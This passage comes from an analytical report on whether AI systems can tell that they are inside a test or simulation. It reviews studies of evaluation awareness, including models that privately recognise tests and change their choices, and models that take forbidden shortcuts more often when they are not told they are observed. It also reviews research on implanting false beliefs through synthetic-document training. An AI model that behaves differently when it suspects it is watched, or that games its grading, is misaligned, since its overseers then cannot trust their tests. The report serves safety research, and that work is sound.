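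Memory control also works on an ideal reasoner. Orseau and Ring proved that an environment can keep altering the reasoner's memory without leaving a contradiction for it to find.

### A mind that no obstacle can stop

It would be circular to answer all of this by saying that a truly general intelligence would find a way, so a villager who never learns about the operators wasn't general enough. That makes the claim true by definition, and someone about to switch on a simbox could predict nothing from it, because they would have to see what the agent discovered before they knew whether it was general. E. Boring's 1923 definition, one of those Legg and Hutter collected, is that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. It sounds just as circular but is more useful, because a psychologist can give the test in advance.

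The definition also leaves open whether such a mind could exist. It couldn't exist in a flawless simulation, because no observation could distinguish it from an unsimulated world. So anyone who relies on this definition still has to show that the simulation has flaws and that the agent will encounter and recognise them, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

A phrase like "sufficiently intelligent" can hide the same circular reasoning. The argument avoids this only if it describes the agent's abilities without mentioning the discovery the agent is supposed to make. Soares mostly does this by saying what an AI would look for, such as a world large enough to explain its own origin, so his critics can ask whether a simulator could fake it.

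The last two columns of the table list the beliefs that the operators can keep false while the agent remains general by that row's definition.

| What "general" means | Must inside beliefs become accurate? | Must outside beliefs become accurate? | What input control can keep false | What memory control can keep false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A design that could learn anything | No | No | Almost any belief | Almost any belief |
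| Success at a wide range of goals in its own world | Yes, about what its actions usually lead to, if the rules stay fixed | No | Outside beliefs, and inside beliefs that its goals don't depend on | Outside beliefs, and inside beliefs that its goals don't depend on |
| An ideal reasoner with unlimited computation | Only about the results of what it actually does | No | Outside beliefs, and beliefs about what it never tries | Inside and outside beliefs |
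| The power to overcome any obstacle to the truth | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | Nothing, by definition | Nothing, by definition |

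## Can today's AI systems tell when their surroundings are artificial?

The nearest thing to a simbox that developers use today is a safety test for a language model. Developers stage a situation in which the model could cause harm and observe what it does. In the audits of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes, a second AI model runs the scenario. It plays the user, invents the results of tools that Mythos 5.1 uses, inserts replies as if Mythos 5.1 had written them, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. The testers therefore have both input control and memory control within that conversation, and the test works best if Mythos 5.1 takes the scenario to be real.

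Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it for real work. In this report's terms, it is an outside belief because it concerns who set up the model's surroundings and why.

Unlike the villager, who grew up inside the test, these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including papers about AI testing. They also have less to discover. A language model often receives only text, whether from a customer or a tester, and has to work out whether the people and consequences in that text are real. Its training data includes accounts of developers testing models all the time, so it has good reason to consider a test likely from the start.

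### Sorting tests from real conversations

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, credit Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of how well AI models recognize tests. In 2025, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of AI conversations from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

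Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and newer tests. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, from both chats and agents' sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five either-or questions, such as whether it comes from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or from real use. If four of the five answers point to a test, the transcript scores 0.8. Models respond differently to different wordings, so the researchers set aside a fifth of the transcripts to find the best questions for each model.

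All 12 models did much better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

Models' internal activity also differs between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used the activity of six open models to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 for every model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, following a power law in which each doubling of size multiplies the ability by about the same factor.

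So recognition rises with capability, but these trends don't show why. Newer models reason better, and their training data may also include more writing about how people test AI. The training data of Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, about a year after Needham's team published its results. A villager who became more intelligent would reason better but would not have read about these tests.

### Real work that looks like a test

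A model can get a high score and still mistake many real conversations for tests, because the score depends only on how it ranks tests relative to real conversations. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, about 50 from each of the same six. The models labeled the session a test in about half of their answers.

Such a model's verdict is weak evidence of whether a conversation is a test. Suppose it answers "test" for 83% of tests, a rate that three leading models exceeded on average on several benchmarks, and for 50% of real conversations. The likelihood ratio is then 83/50, or 1.66, so someone who started at even odds should end up only 62% confident that the conversation was a test. This figure is rough because the two percentages come from trials with different questions. Mentioning testing in the question may also make a model more likely to answer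 "test".

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that AIs can already tell in many circumstances when they are being tested. They cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested and adapts its approach to the kind of test. But their argument also requires an AI to recognise the real world when it gets there, and the models in Li's trial were poor at recognising real work. Those models could only read transcripts, however, and a model that could explore and look for the signs of reality that Soares lists might do better.

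An agent that always suspected it was being tested would be right inside a simbox, but only by luck. Its suspicion could still spoil Cannell's test.

Models may also believe whatever makes their task easier. Anthropic warns that a model can reason itself into believing that part of its surroundings is or isn't simulated, and then take too little care to avoid harm. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 reasoned this way less than Mythos 5 did, and about as much as Claude Opus 5.

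### What the newest models notice

AI models commented on being tested before anyone measured how often they did so. In 2024, during an information retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus suggested that a passage had been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

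A model's statements about testing are a poor guide to what it has noticed. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less than its predecessor, but the review *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Another review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that two measurements of how often that later model mentioned testing pointed in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 voiced suspicion about as often as earlier models, but Anthropic found signs of unvoiced suspicion in its internal activity.

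In the November 2026 audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

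The true rate of recognition could be higher than these percentages, because they leave out every transcript in which the model suspected a test but acted as it would have anyway. The percentages could also be too high if the judge misread what the internal activity meant. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's choices, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

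OpenAI tracks a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. In a tabletop game, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on some hard hacking problems and planted a second solution in the software that ran the test, to see whether the model would exploit it. Astra never tried. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post about the results, notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs, and infers that it recognised the test at least that often. This isn't certain, because a model graded throughout its training might expect grades on real work too. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that the absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and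 that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

A model can notice that a scene is artificial and still be wrong about its purpose. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes writes in its reasoning that an environment is contrived. But it often takes the environment for a puzzle, such as a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to find a hidden piece of text, or decides that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. Gemini then sometimes behaves worse. This weakens the case for trying to make an AI cautious by persuading it that it may be in a simulation.

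Telling a model that it is being tested can show how much it had already worked out. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a contrived environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

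If Fable 5.2 had already been sure that somebody was testing its behaviour, the line should have made little difference. So it probably wasn't sure, even in surroundings that peralice considered very obvious. It may also have read the line as a hint about what the testers wanted. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

### More realistic tests

Anthropic has tried to make its tests more like real use. It connects the model to working computers that are cut off from the outside, sometimes copies the company's internal code onto them, and starts some tests from records of real sessions inside the company. Anthropic says flaws in these computers can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. It uses the real sessions sparingly, partly because a transcript produced by one model looks unusual to another.

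Li and colleagues found that the writing in a transcript affects how real it seems. All six models in their trial judged the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most realistic, mainly because of how Claude writes rather than what its users wanted. A tester could therefore simulate an office flawlessly and still make the model suspicious through the dialogue.

A more direct approach is to make the test out of a real conversation, as Marcus Williams and colleagues proposed on OpenAI's research blog in 2025. The tester removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine messages this way, but the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the scores. Because they were measuring this bias, their results don't show how often the altered conversations passed for real.

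The method also works only briefly, because the recorded conversation is real only up to the point where the new model takes over. If the new model deletes a file that the old one left alone, the record no longer shows what happens next, and the tester has to invent it. The village operators have the same problem after they cure someone at the well.

It is hard to say whether making tests more realistic has made models less likely to recognize them. Anthropic's figures rose between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the difference between the models makes it impossible to isolate the effect of more realistic tests. Li and colleagues got a result more encouraging for testers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They showed it transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software problems and one of professional work. When they asked about the motive behind the conversation, at most 5% of its answers pointed to a test,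 but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, more than 89% did.

Both answers are reasonable because people can build a test out of useful work. The realistic tasks apparently hid the testers' purpose but not the origin of the transcripts. On the professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of a test as decisive, while GPT-5.4 more often discounted those signs and focused on the work itself.

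### Flaws or prior knowledge?

A simulator could fix flaws in the surroundings, and a simbox like Cannell's village would withhold knowledge of AI testing. Many of the clues seem to depend on both the flaws and the knowledge. Any careful reader might notice an out-of-place passage in a long document, but Claude 3 Opus could guess that the passage was a test because it had read about tests. A computer fault is a clue only to a model that knows how computers normally behave. Language models have read about many ordinary offices and programs, whereas the villager has no other world to compare with its own.

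These measurements are therefore good evidence that a test is hard to hide from a mind that has read what people write, but much weaker evidence about the villager. Researchers could separate the two influences by training a model on text that never mentions AI testing and then giving it Li's transcripts to sort. If it did no better than chance, the other models' success would have come from prior knowledge. If it did almost as well as the other models, withholding the idea of a test would protect a simulator much less than Cannell hopes.

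Even in a flawless world whose inhabitants had never heard of AI, an extreme choice could be a clue that the world is artificial. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the clear cases of recognition came mainly in the most extreme scenarios. Testers use such scenarios because everyday choices reveal little about what an agent would do with great power. The final choice in Cannell's test is about as extreme as possible, and a villager might reasonably doubt that such a neat dilemma arose by chance. The operators could make it seem normal by filling the world's history with similar choices, but then the villagers would grow up hearing stories about how a hero is supposed to choose.

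## Do today's AI systems recover withheld facts and correct false ones?

A simulator who wants to keep an agent ignorant can leave a fact out of everything it learns, or teach it something false. Developers have tried both on language models, often hoping to make them safer. Although none of these models was trained in a simulated world, the experiments test whether a model can infer facts it was never told and notice its own mistakes by thinking for longer. The argument for discovery assumes that an agent in a simulation can do both.

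### Finding Paris from a list of distances

In an early test, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about places with names like "City 50337". A typical statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement mentioned this, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it. Each distance places City 50337 on a circle around a known city, and a few such circles cross at a single point, so the statements together identify Paris.

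The researchers then asked the model which city it was, without showing it the statements again or letting it reason in writing. Averaged over five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. They also set four other tasks:

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from unnamed cities to known ones | Which cities they were | Right 56% of the time |
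| Coins | Single tosses of biased coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but better than guessing |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 formulas | The formulas | Good on simple ones such as *x* + 14, poor on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two formulas without names | Which two formulas | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right digit |

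The researchers tested GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out Functions because of the cost, and it did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. In the Coins task, a model had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, and each toss was in a separate training example. The models were therefore combining many pieces of weak evidence, much as the villager would have to with its flawless nails.

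These results show that a model may still infer a fact after every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training data. But GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in training and only had to infer that City 50337 was another name for it. A simulated villager who had never heard of computers would have to come up with the idea of a computer before concluding that one runs the village. Treutlein and colleagues also doubted that the models of 2024 could infer the more complicated facts that matter for safety.

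Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a case closer to an agent discovering its own situation. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then presented replies in one of these styles as the model's own and asked the model for its name.

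When the replies were in German, GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin. It struggled with the other two names, and vowel-heavy replies even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. A villager who had heard a storyteller describe a god that makes things without flaws would face a similar task when it looked at its nails. GPT-4o's results suggest that a mind can know the right hypothesis and see the evidence for it, yet fail to connect them.

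### Removing a whole subject

A simulator could respond to the Paris result by removing the hints too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that might help somebody make a weapon. A program flagged every training document containing at least two terms from a list, about one document in twelve. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, although many were harmless. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

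The resulting models knew little about the dangerous biology but did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They stayed fairly ignorant even after the researchers trained them on related texts for up to 10,000 steps, because they had never learned the material in the first place. The safeguards that developers add after ordinary training leave the knowledge in the model, so a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo them.

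But the filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, for instance in search results. The villager could presumably follow an explanation of computers too, so the operators would have to make sure it never got one.

The filtering results don't contradict the Paris result, because many questions about dangerous biology concern laboratory observations that nobody could work out from general knowledge. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so a larger one might have inferred more from the hints that remained.

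### A model that stops in 1930

Other researchers have withheld everything written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained only on texts from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

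Levine and colleagues gave models of this kind a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved some of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, talkie could write one-line programs, which its makers don't consider notable yet. Still, a model with almost no knowledge of computers learned a little programming from a handful of examples. This is a problem for a simulator who relies on the villagers' lack of the concept, since one stray example could be enough for them to start learning it.

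Modern information also proved hard to keep out of talkie's training data. Futurism found that the model had learned that Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937. Zhang's Chinese report *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (2026) adds that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, because historical documents can be misdated and scanning introduces errors. Cannell's operators would avoid misdated documents by writing their world's texts themselves, but they would use language models trained on text about the modern world, which could introduce anachronisms.

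The hardest test of a model like this is whether it can discover what people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on everything written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on pre-1900 texts and then told it about observations that had puzzled physicists. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the photon, but most of its output sounded like old physics without explaining anything.

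Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that we should expect this, because language models can find patterns in plentiful data and derive theorems from assumptions, but lack the means to leap from a few observations to new assumptions, as Einstein did. He wrote this in January, before AI systems solved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those results make it hard to maintain that AI can't have important new ideas. But mathematics doesn't require observations, so they don't show that an AI could guess the laws of its world from a few odd measurements. The failures of small models trained on old books also don't show that a much more capable model couldn't.

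Zhang also reports an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues. They gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, hoping it would find the law. The model found a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. A villager who learned this way would have separate rules for each valley. It would probably never notice the operators' shortcuts, because it would treat each oddity as one more local rule.

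### Twenty-four false facts

A mind that lacks a fact has a gap in its knowledge, but a false belief has to survive alongside everything else the mind knows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difficult to arrange in a smart AI. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested it by trying to make language models believe 24 false facts, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility:

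| Grade | Example of a false fact | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | What really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Enough science to find the mistake on inspection |
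| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics |

Slocum and colleagues wrote a story several paragraphs long to support each false fact. A good story answers questions the false fact may raise, such as whether the year would still have the same length if gravity followed a different law. Yudkowsky describes liars who get caught because they don't think of a second lie in time to support the first, but these stories supply the second lie in advance.

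They compared three ways of implanting a belief, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting** puts the false fact in the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. The researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and used the best.
- **Mechanistic editing** changes the numbers inside the network that link a subject to a fact, so that "the best temperature for baking cakes" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.
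- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model further on generated texts that treat the false fact as true. The researchers used 40,000 of these for each fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the texts cost about $80 per fact.

The researchers tested whether a model would use its new belief by giving it tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. Mechanistic editing mostly failed this test, but prompted models and those trained on synthetic documents applied their false beliefs widely. For example, a false belief about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

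Only the beliefs from synthetic documents also held up when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Prompted models often went back to the truth, while the models trained on synthetic documents barely changed their answers. In four-turn debates, a second AI model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth, but the trained models often tried to persuade it of the false belief.

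Some of this firmness was reasonable, given the arguments the models faced. One model believed that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment on abortion in 2022, when 59% had rejected it. Its opponent objected that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law at once. The model correctly replied that it could, since a narrow majority is enough. The opponent hadn't offered any evidence about the vote.

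Egregiously false beliefs were brittle. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked what was wrong in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as an error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may hold an implanted belief only in some contexts, or may be playing a role, so researchers can't assume that it believes what they trained it on.

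Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models they had trained to hold a false belief were only role-playing. They told an unmodified model to pretend that it held the belief, then described situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up the subtle falsehoods and the false news stories far more often than the trained models did, which suggests that the trained models weren't just pretending.

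The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. For most implanted beliefs, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Using a smaller model, they then built a probe to distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe detected. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting a trace of that wording.

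### More reasoning, same belief

One of these experiments comes very close to testing the premise that an agent with enough computation will find and correct its errors. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and varied how much it reasoned. They asked for zero to 30 reasoning steps, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to think for between five seconds and a full working day, or forced it to use an exact amount of text. In every case they also told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

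More reasoning made almost no difference. None of the four methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one answer about cakes, Qwen considered 350°F, which it said people commonly recommend, but settled on 450°F. Models switched sides on a question while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

This is evidence against the premise, at least for models like Qwen. The six facts were two egregious ones, two subtle ones and two false news stories, so they all conflicted with something in the model's original training. In the cake example, Qwen's own output included the conflicting advice. The false belief persisted even though the model had a reason to look for the contradiction and time to think.

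In the few cases where models changed their answers, they usually moved from the falsehood to the truth if the falsehood was egregious, but from the truth to the falsehood if it was more plausible. Reasoning seems to have moved them towards whichever claim they found more plausible, which helps only when the falsehood is outlandish. This could help a simulator, because the belief that nobody built the village would probably seem ordinary to a villager.

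However, the researchers stopped the reasoning at 1,200 tokens, or about two pages, because Qwen then began to repeat itself. A model that can't reason usefully for longer than that is a poor proxy for an agent with vast computing power. Slocum and colleagues also suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their firmly held beliefs. If so, the model may be more able to question its beliefs than inclined to, and developers could train later models to question theirs more often.

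The results on model size are harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to explain away. Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs in models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models held them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. Among the models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable held the false beliefs most firmly. The researchers attribute this to larger models learning more from the same amount of training. If they are right, the ability to learn more from the same training makes a mind easier to deceive when the deceiver writes the training material. But GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and the trend might not continue in models that are better at checking what they have learned.

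The method doesn't always work, either. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on synthetic documents at a large scale and reported negative results.

### Learning what a text denies

Before it was trained on the synthetic documents, the Llama model rated many of them as obviously artificial when asked, yet training still made it believe their claims. Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious beliefs.

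In 2026, researchers repeated this with much stronger warnings and named the effect negation neglect. They generated documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with several sentences before and after explaining that the story was invented. They did the same for five other absurd claims and trained Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model than Qwen3-32B, on the results. These are the average rates at which it then endorsed the claims:

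| What the model received | Rate of belief |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The model mostly rejected the claims when it read the documents in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings, but it didn't apply them during training. When the documents also named the real winner, the model still believed the false claims about 40% of the time after training. When the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model mostly learned it correctly.

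Training therefore lets a simulator instill a false belief without the model first weighing it against what it knows, whereas a villager who hears a false story can do so before accepting it. The models in these experiments simply had the belief among their others the next time they reasoned. Although the method works by supplying texts, its effect is closer to memory control than to input control, since it can overwrite something the model already knew.

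Reasoning can sometimes remove such a belief afterwards. One of the researchers had trained another model, Kimi K2.5, on documents about a made-up earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake while reasoning but then dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film, which was a better explanation for the memory than a real earthquake.

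### When a false belief changes its neighbours

The argument for discovery needs a false belief to conflict with true ones, but the conflict could disappear if the false belief changes the beliefs around it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an attempt to measure this effect in two small Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters. The experimenter trained them on synthetic documents, then used a probe to estimate how strongly each model believed various statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, including related statements that the false fact should make more likely. For example, if astronomers have discovered a new dwarf planet, schools have probably updated their science lessons.

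| False fact | 3B model: the fact itself | 3B model: related statements | 8B model: the fact itself | 8B model: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of calculations depend on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The false belief spread to related statements in all three cases in the smaller model, but clearly spread only in the mathematics case in the larger one. After its training on cakes, the larger model believed the false instructions more strongly, but its belief in what followed from them did not increase. Both models are small and the lists of statements are short, so the difference between the models may not hold more generally.

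Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on 40,000 rewordings of one story repeated the false fact when asked directly, but applied it much less often elsewhere than a model trained on many different kinds of document. So if a simulator changed only one of the villager's beliefs, it would conflict with related beliefs, and a careful reasoner could find the conflict. A thorough simulator would change the related beliefs too, so that they supported each other.

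Yudkowsky calls lies contagious and expects the truths around a lie to expose it. In these models, the lie often changed beliefs about related facts instead, so the contagion can help the liar. This can happen because those beliefs are stored in the same network as the lie, whereas the world outside the mind would stay unchanged.

### Evidence from outside

Contradictory evidence weakened the implanted beliefs much more than argument did. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out facts inconsistent with a false belief, the models usually kept the belief and responded that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". But when the researchers made it look as if a model had searched the web and found a full account of the truth, the model often gave up the belief. The researchers warn that an AI agent working in the real world could lose an implanted belief this way.

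The models were deferring to whatever the search returned, though, rather than investigating well. The researchers also gave an unmodified model a fake search result that supported the falsehood, and for most kinds of fact it accepted this about as readily as the trained models had accepted the truth. An agent like this would correct its errors if its sources were accurate, but not if the simulator wrote the search results.

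A more capable agent might look for a second source or test the claim itself. The models in these experiments could do neither, because the researchers gave them only one search result and nothing to measure. An agent with a kitchen could bake one cake at 350°F and another at 450°F, and would probably learn more from tasting them than Qwen did by reasoning alone. If the kitchen were simulated, though, the operators would control how the cakes turned out.
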